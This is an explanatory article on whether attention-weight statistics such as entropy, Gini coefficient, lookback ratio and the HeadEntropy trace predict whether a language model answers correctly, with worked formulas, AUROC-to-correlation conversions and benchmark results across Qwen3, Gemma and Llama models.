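# Do token-importance statistics predict whether a language model answers a question correctly?

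## What is predicted, and from what

Token-importance statistics summarise how much weight a language model gave each piece of a text while processing it. Language models write wrong answers as fluently as right ones, and checking answers by hand is slow, so researchers look for signs of error inside the model. The model already computes these importance weights when it answers, so using them doesn't require a second answer or an outside judge. Reading them does require access to the model's internals, so most of the evidence comes from small and mid-sized "open-weight" models, whose developers publish the parameters.

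*Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness* (Ostmeier, Axelrod and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a parent who has 500 mg aspirin tablets and asks whether one is suitable for a fever at a body weight of 24 kg. The model recommends half a tablet, since the standard dose is 10–15 mg per kilogram, or roughly 250 mg at that weight. The arithmetic is correct, but the answer is wrong. The weight implies that the patient is a child, and doctors avoid aspirin in feverish children because of its link to Reye's syndrome, a rare and dangerous illness.

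Ostmeier and colleagues propose that the model's attention focuses sharply on the body weight when it calculates the dose, while the attention that should connect that figure to the warning about children stays diffuse. They offer this as an illustration and report no measured attention weights for it. But if wrong answers in general came with a recognisable pattern of attention, a program could flag them without any medical knowledge.

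### Tokens, heads and weights

Language models process and produce text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass the tokens through a stack of layers, each containing several attention heads. For each token, a head combines information from that token and the ones before it. The attention weight of each of these tokens is its share of the head's attention, between 0 and 1.

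The head arrives at these shares in two steps. It first computes a raw score for each available token, by comparing a vector that belongs to the current token (the query) with a vector that belongs to the other one (the key). A function called softmax then turns the scores $x_1, x_2, \dots$ into weights:

$$w_i = \frac{e^{x_i}}{\sum_j e^{x_j}}$$

Suppose three tokens have scores of 2, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so the weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Softmax weights always sum to one, so one token can gain weight only if others lose it, and a head's full weight is spread over the tokens even when none of them is useful. The average weight per token also falls with length, from about 0.04 in a text of 26 tokens to below 0.001 in a text of 1,243.

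Qwen3-1.7B is a small model with 448 attention heads (28 layers of 16), compared with 4,096 in Qwen3-32B. Those 448 heads still produce about 157,000 attention weights for a question of 26 tokens and about 346 million for one of 1,243 tokens, the average question lengths that Ostmeier and colleagues report for the model on two of their benchmarks. Because so many weights can't be compared directly with a grade, researchers reduce them to one number per question. This number is either a spread statistic such as entropy, which describes how concentrated the weights are, or a location statistic, which describes how much weight falls on a chosen set of tokens.

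The reduction loses a good deal of information because heads do different jobs. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum et al., 2023) traces how Chinchilla answers multiple-choice questions. Some heads attend from the last token to the content of the correct option and carry that information forward. Other heads use it to select the option's letter and raise that letter's output probability. *How LLMs Are Persuaded* (2026) describes "decision heads", which attend mainly to the content of the options, whereas Chinchilla's letter heads attend to the labels. Averaging over all heads mixes these heads with hundreds of others, which is the reason *Counting on Thinking* (2026) gives for selecting heads before measuring how much attention goes to the evidence.

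An attention weight also does not measure influence. *Deneb-Vritra* (2026) compares attention weights with the effect of blocking the attention, and finds that the weights indicate the importance of layers fairly well but that of single heads poorly. A statistic can still predict errors even if it has nothing to do with their cause.

### Items, tasks and three different questions

An item is one question with one graded answer, and a task is a set of items of one kind, usually a benchmark. The grade is normally either right or wrong, with no partial credit, so the aspirin reply would score zero despite its correct arithmetic. Ostmeier and colleagues count an answer as right if it matches the reference answer exactly or, on multiple-choice questions, if it names the right option.

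The accuracies reported for five models show where the word "predict" can apply. TriviaQA contains general-knowledge questions, HotpotQA contains questions whose answers are spread across several supplied passages, and MedMCQA contains medical multiple-choice questions.

| Model | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | MedMCQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 33% | 38% | 29% |
| Qwen3-8B | 58% | 57% | 39% |
| Qwen3-32B | 69% | – | 57% |
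| Llama-3.1-8B | 45% | 38% | 50% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 59% | 58% | 43% |

In one cell, Qwen3-8B answered 58% of 17,944 trivia questions correctly, giving about 10,400 right answers and 7,500 wrong ones. The within-task correlation measures whether the statistic tends to differ between these two groups. This is the correlation that matters to a person deciding whether to trust a single reply. If a score works at this level, users can discard the doubtful answers and the remaining ones will be more accurate on average. *Towards Generation-Efficient Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) evaluates scores partly by that gain.

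It can be hard to predict from attention patterns whether a model is correct. *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models* (2026) trained a probe, a small classifier fitted to labelled examples, to use these patterns to tell a model's correct code predictions from its incorrect ones. The probe classified 55–60% of cases correctly when the model predicted identifiers or strings, and just over 70% when the model predicted the end of a line.

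Each row of the table shows one model's accuracy on different tasks. Qwen3-8B, for example, does much better on trivia than on medicine. The between-task correlation measures whether the model's average statistic varies with its accuracy across tasks. It is relevant to explaining why a benchmark is hard, and it does not assess individual answers. Each column compares models on the same task. On TriviaQA, Qwen3's accuracy rises from 33% to 69% with model size. A statistic that rose with accuracy could help people choose between models, or help developers rank them without grading thousands of answers.

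Much of the published evidence concerns averages. *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (2025) reports that accuracy on questions about images is higher with sets of option labels on which certain attention heads concentrate more decisively. Because the comparison is between label sets, it can help in choosing a prompt format but does not show which answers to believe. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) cites work by Fang and colleagues in which a model's perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts a text) correlates at about −0.96 with task performance when perplexity is computed only on the 9% of tokens that count as key. This very strong correlation is between aggregates, so it does not imply near-certainty about an individual answer.

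The same statistic can predict correctness at one level but not at another. *When are likely answers right?* (Zenn and Geiping, 2026) shows this for the probability that a model assigns to its whole answer, a statistic that doesn't involve attention. Within a benchmark, more probable answers are often more likely to be correct. But when Zenn and Geiping changed how the model picks its words so that it produced more probable answers, accuracy did not reliably improve. Among repeated answers to the same prompt, the more probable ones were not consistently better. Attention weights could show the same disagreement between levels, so anyone claiming that a statistic "correlates with correctness" needs to specify the level.

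### Correlation with a yes or no

To correlate a statistic with correctness, researchers code right answers as 1 and wrong answers as 0 and compute the ordinary Pearson correlation. With one variable of this two-valued kind it goes by the name of point-biserial correlation, and it reduces to a simple expression:

$$r = \frac{M_1 - M_0}{s}\sqrt{pq}$$

$M_1$ and $M_0$ are the averages of the statistic among right and wrong answers, $s$ is its standard deviation over all items, and $p$ and $q$ are the proportions of right and wrong answers. When half the answers are right, the square root equals 0.5, so an r of 0.05 means the two averages are a tenth of a standard deviation apart.

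The more common measure in this field is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Suppose three correct answers score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5, and two wrong ones score 0.7 and 0.4. There are six ways to pair a correct answer with a wrong one, and the correct answer scores higher in four of them, so the AUROC is 0.67. Random scores give 0.5 on average, and perfect separation gives 1.

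A value well below 0.5 is also informative, since reversing the score would raise it above 0.5, but only if one knows that the score needs reversing. Ostmeier and colleagues tested a rival score, mean ICR, which came out at 0.271 on Qwen3-1.7B and 0.773 on Gemma-4-12B, so it would need reversing for the first model but not the second.

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it suits attention statistics, which need not be probabilities. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) distinguishes this ability to rank answers from calibration. If a model is calibrated, the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. A model can rank its answers well and still be poorly calibrated. In *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026), a test on medical examination questions and case descriptions, Microsoft-Decision-1 reached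 an AUROC of 0.811 but was markedly overconfident.

In the same study, the researchers computed an AUROC only where a model had at least five right and five wrong answers, and the strongest models made too few mistakes on one of the examinations to qualify. Testing whether a statistic predicts a model's errors therefore takes more items as the model gets better at the task.

Since some studies report r and others AUROC, a reader needs a way to convert. Salgado (2018), in *Transforming the area under the normal curve (AUC) into Cohen's d*, gives tables and formulas for the case in which the scores of both groups follow normal distributions with equal variance. One first looks up $z$, the point below which a standard normal distribution has a share of its area equal to the AUROC. Multiplying by $\sqrt{2}$ gives $d$, the distance between the group averages in units of the standard deviation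 within a group. Then

$$r = \frac{d}{\sqrt{d^2 + 1/(pq)}}$$

and $1/(pq)$ equals 4 when right and wrong answers are equally common. Ostmeier and colleagues report an average AUROC of 0.736 for their attention statistic, across models and benchmarks. That gives $z$ = 0.631 and $d$ = 0.892, and so an r of about 0.41.

The table compares this value with two others. Its last column, which follows from the same assumptions, gives the share of answers that the best single cut-off would classify correctly when half the answers are right. Guessing would classify 50% correctly.

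| AUROC | r, half of answers right | r, 10% or 90% right | Correctly classified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.528 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 52% |
| 0.695 | 0.34 | 0.21 | 64% |
| 0.736 | 0.41 | 0.26 | 67% |

The third column shows why r should not be compared across tasks of different difficulty. A statistic that ranks answers equally well on two tasks has a smaller r on the one where nearly all answers are right, or nearly all wrong. The conversions also assume normal distributions, but attention statistics have upper and lower limits and are often skewed. Taking their logarithm would change r but not AUROC. The conversions are therefore accurate enough only for rough comparisons between studies.

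Neither r nor AUROC measures how many answers are right. On a task where most answers are wrong, a statistic can rank them fairly well and the answers it ranks highest may still be mostly wrong. One such task is the set of visual puzzles in *Mind's Eye* (Sinha, Kanade and colleagues, 2026), on which even the best of 18 models stayed below 50% accuracy. The paper's analysis of attention suggests that the models can locate the relevant answer region and still fail to reason reliably about what it contains.

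Zenn and Geiping sort the items of a benchmark into ten bins by probability and correlate the bins' averages, which gives a nearly perfect correlation on a set of mathematics problems. Averaging removes most of the variation between single items, so this correlation greatly overstates how well probability predicts whether a single answer is correct. With 5,000 items and half the answers right, an r of 0.05 over single items would typically become about 0.7 over ten bins.

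A large sample can also make a weak predictor look useful. Over 5,000 items, an r of 0.05 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.02 to 0.08. The interval excludes zero, so the relation is almost certainly real, and it may matter to a researcher with a theory about attention. But it is little use to someone deciding whether to trust a single answer, because learning that the statistic is in the more favorable half of its values would raise the chance of a correct answer only from 50% to 52%. *Variable selection for causal inference, prediction, and descriptive research* warns that very small associations become statistically significant in large datasets, and Lo, Chernoff and colleagues (2015), in *Why significant variables aren't automatically good predictors*, explain why greater significance need not bring better prediction.

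Comparisons between tasks have the opposite problem, because each task supplies only one data point however many items it contains. Even a correlation of 0.8 across five benchmarks has a 95% confidence interval of about −0.3 to 0.99.

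## Turning token weights into one number per question

Turning a model's attention weights into one number per question requires choosing what to measure as importance, which heads and layers to include, where in the text to measure it, and which formula to apply. Studies of "attention" often differ on several of these choices, which limits how comparable their results are.

### What to measure as importance

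The attention weight is the cheapest measure, but it is only half of what a token contributes to a head. Each token also has a value vector, which holds the information that the head can take from it. The head's output is the sum of these vectors, each multiplied by its token's weight:

$$a = \sum_i w_i v_i$$

A token with a large weight and a tiny value vector adds almost nothing to this sum. *Reformulating KV Cache Eviction Problem for Long-Context LLM Inference* (2026) compares the weights in Mistral-7B with the size of the value contributions for a stretch of text. Some tokens score high on both, but the overall patterns clearly differ.

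The difference matters to engineers who want to save memory. A model stores the keys and values of earlier tokens in a "KV cache", which grows with the text, and eviction methods discard the entries that the model seems least likely to need. *DepthKV* (2026) describes a rule that multiplies the attention a token has received by the size of its value vector. *DropKV* (2026) scores a token by how much a head's output changes when that token disappears. The remaining weights then grow until they add up to one again, and the size of the change is

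$$\frac{w_j}{1-w_j}\,\lVert a - v_j\rVert$$

The first factor is 1.5 for a weight of 0.60 and about 0.05 for a weight of 0.05. But if $v_j$ equals $a$, the change is zero whatever the weight, because the other tokens produce the same output without token $j$.

Gradients measure how much the model's output would move if a token's representation changed slightly. Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026), in *Jacobian Scopes*, define the influence of token $t$ as

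$$\left\lVert u^{\top}\frac{\partial y}{\partial x_t}\right\rVert$$

Here $x_t$ is the vector that represents the token at the input, and $y$ is the final internal vector from which the model computes the probabilities of the next token. The researcher can choose the direction $u$ to measure, for example, each token's influence on the score of a particular output word or on the model's confidence. One backward pass through the model gives the scores of all tokens. Unlike an attention weight, a gradient covers the whole computation from input to output, but it describes only the effect of small changes to the input.

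The most direct measure of importance is how far the probability of the answer falls when researchers delete part of the text and run the model again. Deleting each token in turn from a 1,243-token question would take 1,243 extra runs, so they often delete whole sentences or paragraphs instead.

The effect of removal also depends on which answer's probability one tracks. *TwinKV* (Chen, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) measures the fall in the probability of the correct answer, while *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) measures the fall for the response the model gave. These quantities differ when the model is wrong, because a passage can be vital to the correct answer and play no part in the mistaken one. Only the second can be used to predict errors, since anyone who has the correct answer can grade the response directly.

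### Heads, layers and positions

Cohen-Wang and colleagues use a report of an American football game to show how attention heads differ. They asked Phi-3.5-mini for the length of kicker Neil Rackers' shortest field goal, and it correctly answered 21 yards. One head in layer 19 attended strongly to "27", "21" and "25", the lengths of his three field goals. A head in layer 6 and another in layer 25 attended to seemingly unrelated words. Averaging over all heads gave the highest score to an apparently arbitrary token.

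Their method, AT2, replaces the plain average with a weighted one. Let $A_{\ell h}(s)$ be the attention that head $h$ in layer $\ell$ gives to passage $s$, averaged over the tokens of the response. The passage's score is

$$\text{score}(s) = \sum_{\ell,h} \theta_{\ell h}\, A_{\ell h}(s)$$

with one coefficient $\theta$ per head. To fit the coefficients, the researchers took 2,000 training examples and made 32 altered versions of each, leaving out every token with a probability of one half. They then chose the coefficients whose scores best predicted how the probability of the response changed. This costs about as much as 64,000 runs of the model, but only once. Scoring a new response afterwards takes less than half the time of a single run. The training doesn't use grades, so the coefficients reflect what influences a response and not whether it is right.

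Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested AT2 on summarising, question answering and reasoning, with 400 examples per dataset. It predicted the effect of removals consistently better than the plain average, better than a gradient measure, and about as well as a separate model fitted to many removals for each example. The gain over the plain average was largest where that average did poorly, as with Phi-3.5-mini. Coefficients trained on a general set of examples worked about as well as those trained on the task itself. They also used the scores to cut irrelevant passages from 4,000 HotpotQA questions, which improved the answers more than cutting by average attention did.

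The choice of layer also matters. *CLAA* uses a human reference answer to rank a prompt's tokens in hindsight, then compares this ranking with those that attention-based shortcuts produce at each layer. The shortcuts' rankings get much worse at specific layers. Combining scores from consecutive layers removes these drops, although the best shortcut still falls short of the hindsight ranking. A statistic from a single layer could therefore fail because of the layer chosen, even if attention elsewhere in the model is informative.

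The reading position determines which tokens' attention enters the statistic. The last token of the prompt is a common choice because the model produces the first word of its answer from there, and its attention can be measured before the model writes anything. Measuring attention from the answer tokens requires the answer first, but it includes the steps in which the model copies a figure or a name. Averaging over all the answer tokens can hide those steps. If an attention head gives the key number a weight of 0.80 in one step and zero in nineteen others, the average weight is 0.04.

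A further option is to add up the attention that a token receives from all later tokens, as the eviction method H2O does:

$$s_j = \sum_{i=j+1}^{N} w_{ij}$$

where $w_{ij}$ is the weight that token $i$ gives to token $j$. This total favours early tokens, because more tokens come after them. Suppose a head spreads its attention perfectly evenly over a text of four tokens. The first token then receives 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 = 1.08, the third receives 0.25, and the fourth receives nothing. The head made no distinction between them, yet the first token appears four times as important as the third. One correction, which Chen and colleagues apply when they test H2O, is to divide each total by the number of tokens that could attend to it.

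### From five weights to a statistic

Suppose one head, at one position, splits its attention across five tokens with weights of 0.60, 0.20, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.05. The first token marks the start of the text, the second and third come from the supplied context, and the last two come from the answer so far. The second token contains the evidence.

Shannon entropy is the usual spread statistic:

$$H = -\sum_i w_i \ln w_i$$

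Entropy is zero if one token receives all the weight and reaches its maximum, $\ln n$, if all $n$ tokens receive the same weight. In the five-token example, it is 1.16 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Because the maximum rises with the length of the text, researchers often divide entropy by it, which here gives 1.16 / ln 5 = 0.72.

The 2-Rényi entropy depends on the sum of the squared weights, so the largest weights dominate it:

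$$H_2 = -\ln \sum_i w_i^2$$

The squares add up to 0.415, which gives a 2-Rényi entropy of 0.88. Another head with weights of 0.45, 0.45, 0.10, 0 and 0 has the same sum and so the same 2-Rényi entropy, but its Shannon entropy is 0.95 instead of 1.16. Shannon entropy distinguishes a head that gives a little weight to every token from one that gives no weight to two of them, but 2-Rényi entropy doesn't in this case.

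The Gini coefficient, which economists use for income inequality, sorts the weights from smallest to largest:

$$G = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (2i-n-1)\,w_{(i)}$$

The Gini coefficient is 0 when attention is spread evenly and $(n-1)/n$ when it is all on one of $n$ tokens, or 0.80 for five tokens. The example gives 0.50. A high Gini coefficient means concentrated attention, whereas high entropy means diffuse attention, so the same relation to correctness appears with opposite signs for the two measures.

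None of these three statistics changes if the weights swap places. A head that puts 0.60 on the evidence and one that puts 0.60 on a comma have the same entropy. Location statistics are sensitive to this. The simplest is the share of attention on a chosen set of tokens $S$, which in the example is 0.20 for the evidence:

$$\text{share}(S) = \sum_{i \in S} w_i$$

The lookback ratio is a location statistic for answers that the model bases on a supplied text. It compares the average weight on a token of the context, here counting the opening marker, with the average weight on a token that the model has already generated:

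$$\text{lookback ratio} = \frac{\bar w_{\text{context}}}{\bar w_{\text{context}} + \bar w_{\text{generated}}}$$

In the example the averages are 0.30 and 0.05, so the ratio is 0.86. A low ratio means the model attends mostly to its own words. Nobody has to mark the evidence to compute the ratio, but it doesn't separate the relevant part of the context from the rest.

These formulas apply to one head at one position, and the result for several heads depends on whether a researcher averages them before or after applying the formula. If one head attends only to the word "Paris" and another only to "1889", each has an entropy of zero, so their average entropy is also zero. Averaging the weights first gives 0.50 on each word and an entropy of 0.69. The entropy of the averaged weights is never lower than the average entropy of the heads, so a high value may mean only that the heads attend to different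 words.

### Attention sinks

The opening marker in the example receives 60% of the attention, although it carries no information about the question. A token that receives much more attention than its content warrants is called an attention sink, and the first token of a text is often one. Many researchers leave the sink out and rescale the other weights to add up to one, which here gives 0.50, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.125.

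| Statistic | With the sink | Without the sink |
|---|---|---|
| Shannon entropy | 1.16 | 1.21 |
| Shannon entropy, normalised | 0.72 | 0.875 |
| 2-Rényi entropy | 0.88 | 1.07 |
| Gini coefficient | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| Share on the evidence | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Lookback ratio | 0.86 | 0.75 |

What looked like a fairly concentrated head is a diffuse one with a large sink. For a sink with weight $s$, the entropy splits into two parts:

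$$H = h(s) + (1-s)\,H_{\text{rest}}$$

The term $h(s) = -s\ln s-(1-s)\ln(1-s)$ depends only on the sink's weight $s$, and $H_{\text{rest}}$ is the entropy of the other tokens' rescaled weights. If the sink's weight rises from 0.60 to 0.90 while the other tokens keep their proportions, normalised entropy falls from 0.72 to 0.28. A correlation between entropy and correctness may therefore come from the sink's weight. But leaving out the sink discards information about how little attention the head gives the rest of the text. If a head puts 99.9% of its attention on the sink, rescaling makes the remaining 0.1% count as much as any other head's remainder. Reporting the sink's weight separately from the entropy of the rescaled weights keeps both pieces of information.

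Attention sinks can also inflate importance scores based on gradients or removal. Liu and colleagues found elevated influence scores for early tokens when a model continued a random series of numbers, which they attribute to the attention sink. For removal, suppose a sink has a weight of 0.60 and a value vector close to zero. Deleting it raises the total weight of the other tokens from 0.40 to 1, so the head's output becomes about 2.5 times as large. A removal test would therefore score the token as highly important even though it holds no information about the question. Most eviction systems keep a few sink tokens permanently, according to the survey *Towards Efficient Large Language Model Serving* (2026).

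With so many options, some statistic will appear predictive by chance. For the 448 heads of Qwen3-1.7B, three spread statistics at three reading positions make 4,032 candidates. If these were independent and unrelated to correctness, the strongest would still typically reach a correlation (r) of about 0.17 with correctness on 500 questions. Statistics from real heads are correlated, which reduces the effect somewhat. The remedy is to choose the statistic on one set of questions and test it on another.

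### Does attention measure importance?

The most negative result comes from Chen and colleagues, who proposed an eviction method that uses no attention weights. They split long texts into paragraphs and recorded how much attention each paragraph received from the final position, averaged over all heads of the last four layers. Then they removed one paragraph at a time and measured the drop in the probability of the correct answer. Across 136 paragraphs, the rank correlation between attention and this drop was −0.004. Some paragraphs that received almost no attention were among the most useful.

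Because the sample is small, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.17 to 0.16, which rules out a strong relation but not a weak one. The correlation also pools paragraphs from different questions. A paragraph's share of attention depends partly on how many other paragraphs there are, and its usefulness depends on how much the question needs the text, so pooling could hide a relation within each question. The correlation uses the standard average of attention over heads at one position, which Cohen-Wang and colleagues found unreliable for some models.

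Removing one paragraph at a time is also an imperfect measure. If two paragraphs mention the answer, removing either one changes little, so both look useless even if the model relied on them. Repetition is common. Chen and colleagues tested Qwen3-4B on 15 documents from each of six tasks and found that 37–47% of tokens had a near-duplicate key elsewhere in the text, though some of these came from repeated templates or code rather than repeated facts. AT2's training is less exposed to the problem because it leaves out about half the tokens at once, so two single-token copies of a fact disappear together about a quarter of the time.

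Earlier work suggests that attention weights only partly reflect influence on the output. Cohen-Wang and colleagues cite two studies on this. Jain and Wallace (2019) found that attention weights correlate poorly with gradients and can often be changed without substantially changing the output. Serrano and Smith (2019) found that attention weights predict the effect of setting a weight to zero, but that gradients predict it better. *EpiKV* (2026) reports that changes in the model's internal state in certain middle layers track the effect of removal more closely than accumulated attention does.

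Gradient-based importance scores agree reasonably well with the effect of removing tokens. Liu and colleagues blanked out the 5, 10 and 20% of tokens with the highest influence scores and measured the fall in the log-probability of the correct next word. On LLaMA-3.2 1B, using passages whose last word depends on distant context, their summary score was −1.32 for the best gradient measures and −0.26 for random tokens. A more negative score means a larger fall. But gradient measures differ from one another. On Gemma-3 1B with the same passages, one older method scored −0.64 and another −1.56. The comparison didn't include attention weights.

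In most texts, nobody knows which tokens matter. Zhang, Wang and colleagues avoided this problem in *The Fragile Truth of Saliency* by using a needle-in-a-haystack test. They hid the sentence 'The password to get into the zone of Hagazin is "Yin"' in a long irrelevant text and asked the model for the password. After confirming that the model answered correctly, they computed the share of importance that each method assigned to the instructions, the hidden sentence and the question. The table shows this percentage for five methods. TokenSHAP estimates importance by removing different combinations of tokens, and uniform scores give every token the same importance.

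| Method | LLaMA2-7B, 1,000 tokens | LLaMA2-7B, 4,000 tokens | Mistral-7B, 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform scores | 7.5 | 1.9 | 0.7 |
| Gradient norm | 11.5 | 2.3 | 1.2 |
| TokenSHAP (removal) | 17.7 | 5.2 | 3.7 |
| AT2 (weighted attention) | 21.2 | 6.6 | 5.6 |
| Attention bias optimisation | 41.8 | 18.8 | 15.4 |

Every method assigned most of the importance to irrelevant text, and a heat map for AT2 shows much of it on punctuation and common words such as "the" and "of". Zhang and colleagues conclude that existing methods collapse in long texts, which is a little too harsh because the relevant tokens also make up a smaller part of longer texts. AT2 assigned these tokens 2.8 times the share they would get if importance were spread evenly at 1,000 tokens, and 7.8 times at 10,000, though the two results come from different models.

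Relevant tokens can also have a low share of the total score when the ranking is perfect. If each of 75 relevant tokens scores 3 and each of 925 irrelevant ones scores 1, the relevant tokens all rank at the top but hold only 20% of the total. In another test, which depends only on ranking, Zhang and colleagues deleted the lowest-ranked tokens from multiple-choice questions about long texts and measured the accuracy of Qwen3-14B. With half the tokens deleted, accuracy was about 80% for both gradient norm and AT2, against 46% for uniform scores. With 95% deleted, accuracy was 10% for gradient norm and 36% for AT2. *CLAA* similarly finds that 10% of the prompt tokens are enough to match full-text performance on a set of long-text tasks when the reference answer guides the selection. A method can therefore rank tokens well enough to decide which to delete while its scores are too noisy for a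 location statistic, which adds them up.

Attention bias optimisation, the method that Zhang and colleagues propose, did best in both tests. It adds an adjustable bias to the raw attention score of each token, before softmax, and uses the same bias in all heads and layers. It then searches for biases $\alpha_i$ that make the model's answer $y$ as probable as possible, with a penalty on large biases:

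$$-\log p(y \mid x, \alpha) + \lambda \sum_i \sigma(\alpha_i)$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes each bias into the range from 0 to 1 and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The resulting biases serve as importance scores. They show where extra attention would support the answer, which is different from where the attention went when the model produced it. The search also has to run separately for each answer, so it is much more expensive than reading off weights.

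Importance scores may be unnecessary for some purposes. In *Random Attention*, Wang and colleagues (2026) kept the prompt in the cache and discarded other tokens at random within each head. This matched the best score-based eviction method, according to a summary by the education site DAIR.AI. Because the prompt stays intact, the result concerns the text that the model generates while reasoning, much of which may be redundant. It does not show whether scores can identify the important parts of a question.

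Token weights might matter when a model misreads a question. Zhang and colleagues collected 50 school mathematics problems that a model had answered wrongly because it misread or overlooked a word. In one, 20% of the students in a class take contemporary dance and 25% of the remaining students take jazz, but the model took 25% of the whole class. Increasing the model's attention to "remaining" led it to the right answer, and the same method corrected 45 of the 50 problems. However, the researchers picked the problems and the words by hand, knowing what had gone wrong. A statistic that predicts errors would have to pick up the overlooked word without that knowledge.

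## Does the spread of attention predict a correct answer?

A program can compute a spread statistic for any question without anyone marking the important words. Ostmeier and colleagues built their method, HeadEntropy, on such a statistic and tested it on five models and five datasets. Without any training, it ranks a right answer above a wrong one about 74% of the time on average, ranging from 54% for one model to 82% for another.

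### Why diffuse attention might accompany errors

HeadEntropy measures how much a head's attention weights would change if its raw scores changed slightly. Suppose a head divides its attention equally between two tokens. Raising the first token's score by 0.1 moves its weight from 0.50 to 0.525. If the weights are 0.99 and 0.01 instead, raising the first token's score by 0.1 moves its weight only from 0.99 to 0.991.

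The softmax Jacobian, $J$, is the table of all these sensitivities. The entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the rate at which the weight $w_i$ changes with the score $x_j$, and the entries on the diagonal are $w_i(1-w_i)$. Because the weights add up to one, the sum of the diagonal (the trace) has a simple form:

$$\operatorname{trace}(J) = \sum_i w_i(1-w_i) = 1-\sum_i w_i^2 = 1-e^{-H_2}$$

$H_2$ is the 2-Rényi entropy. The trace contains the same information as this entropy, and computing the trace requires no gradients. A head that attends to a single token has a trace of 0, and one that attends evenly to $n$ tokens has a trace of $1-1/n$. The five-token head from the previous section, whose squared weights sum to 0.415, has a trace of 0.585.

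Ostmeier and colleagues suppose that correct answers rest on associations that training has reinforced, and that the heads carrying these associations have settled into sharp attention patterns, while further training would still change diffuse heads. If so, an answer that depends on many diffuse heads has less support in the training data, and higher entropy should mean more errors. Checking this explanation directly would require searching the training data for the associations behind each answer, and most developers don't release that data.

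The formula is exact, but it does not establish a link to correctness. A head that puts 99% of its weight on an attention sink, or on the wrong date in a passage, also has a trace close to zero. The size of a real training update also depends on the gradient that reaches the head from the rest of the model. Ostmeier and colleagues did not measure this gradient, and they describe the connection with training as a motivation for the method.

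They tested whether learning sharpens attention, using five checkpoints from the training of OLMo-2-1B, a small open model. At each checkpoint, they ran the model on 1,000 TriviaQA questions together with the correct answers and recorded the trace of every attention head. For each transition between consecutive checkpoints, they ranked the questions by how much the probability of the correct answer rose. They labeled the top tenth "learned" and the bottom tenth "unlearned", and used the other 80% as a control group. On learned questions, the trace fell below the control group's at all four transitions. On unlearned questions, it stayed close to the control group's.

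The effect is very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 1.8 × 10⁻¹²), but it is tiny. The pooled figure for learned questions is −0.0035, on a scale from 0 to 1. The experiment also follows the same text, with the correct answer supplied, through training. When a model answers by itself, right and wrong answers are different texts, so their attention could differ for many other reasons. The checkpoints make the hypothesis more plausible, but they don't show that the trace can detect errors.

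### Results without training

To score an answer, HeadEntropy averages the trace over the tokens of one section of the text, such as the question, the reasoning or the answer. It then averages over all heads and reverses the sign, so that a higher score should indicate a correct answer. Scoring adds less than 1% to the computation needed to produce the answer.

Besides TriviaQA, HotpotQA and MedMCQA, the researchers used FEVER, which contains claims to check against evidence, and MATH, a set of mathematics problems. The test sets range from 4,183 questions for MedMCQA to 20,000 for FEVER. Qwen3-32B has no results on HotpotQA, which leaves 24 model-dataset pairs.

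The paper compares HeadEntropy with six other scores that need no training. Token entropy measures how uncertain the model was about each next word. Stated certainty is the rating from 0 to 100 that the model gives its own answer when prompted. The attention score, from LLM-Check, uses the attention in a single layer four-fifths of the way through the model. The remaining three are the mean lookback ratio, the average internal state in the final layer, and mean ICR, which tracks the flow of information through the model. The table gives the AUROC of each score, averaged over the models.

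| Score | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | MedMCQA | FEVER | MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HeadEntropy | 0.693 | 0.668 | 0.806 | 0.632 | 0.879 | 0.736 |
| Attention score | 0.659 | 0.616 | 0.721 | 0.549 | 0.882 | 0.685 |
| Stated certainty | 0.657 | 0.621 | 0.689 | 0.619 | 0.688 | 0.655 |
| Token entropy | 0.609 | 0.657 | 0.684 | 0.578 | 0.700 | 0.646 |
| Final-layer state | 0.579 | 0.516 | 0.601 | 0.575 | 0.712 | 0.597 |
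| Lookback ratio | 0.719 | 0.596 | 0.596 | 0.645 | 0.376 | 0.586 |
| Mean ICR | 0.482 | 0.491 | 0.500 | 0.509 | 0.474 | 0.491 |

HeadEntropy ranks first or second on every dataset and beats each competing method in 17 to 20 of the 24 pairs. Its usefulness depends on the task. Under the same normal-distribution assumptions as before, and if half the answers are right, the best cut-off would classify about 80% of answers correctly on MATH but only 59% on FEVER.

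The mean lookback ratio predicted correct answers best on TriviaQA, which supplies no text beyond the question, and clearly worse on HotpotQA, where the answer is in the supplied passages. This is unexpected because Chuang and colleagues (2024) designed the Lookback Lens, the method that uses this ratio, to detect statements that a supplied text does not support. A high ratio should therefore mean a better-grounded answer.

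On MATH the ratio's AUROC was 0.376, so correct answers tended to have lower ratios than wrong ones. A plausible reason is that a model solving a problem in several steps has to attend to its own intermediate results. By contrast, HeadEntropy's average AUROC stayed above 0.5 on every dataset, in the direction hypothesized in advance.

### The exception of Llama

The differences between models are larger than those between datasets. Here each AUROC is an average over the datasets.

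| Model | HeadEntropy | Attention score | Lookback ratio | Token entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.815 | 0.769 | 0.656 | 0.580 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.821 | 0.743 | 0.652 | 0.628 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.800 | 0.691 | 0.611 | 0.576 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 0.733 | 0.740 | 0.499 | 0.706 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.536 | 0.501 | 0.516 | 0.723 |

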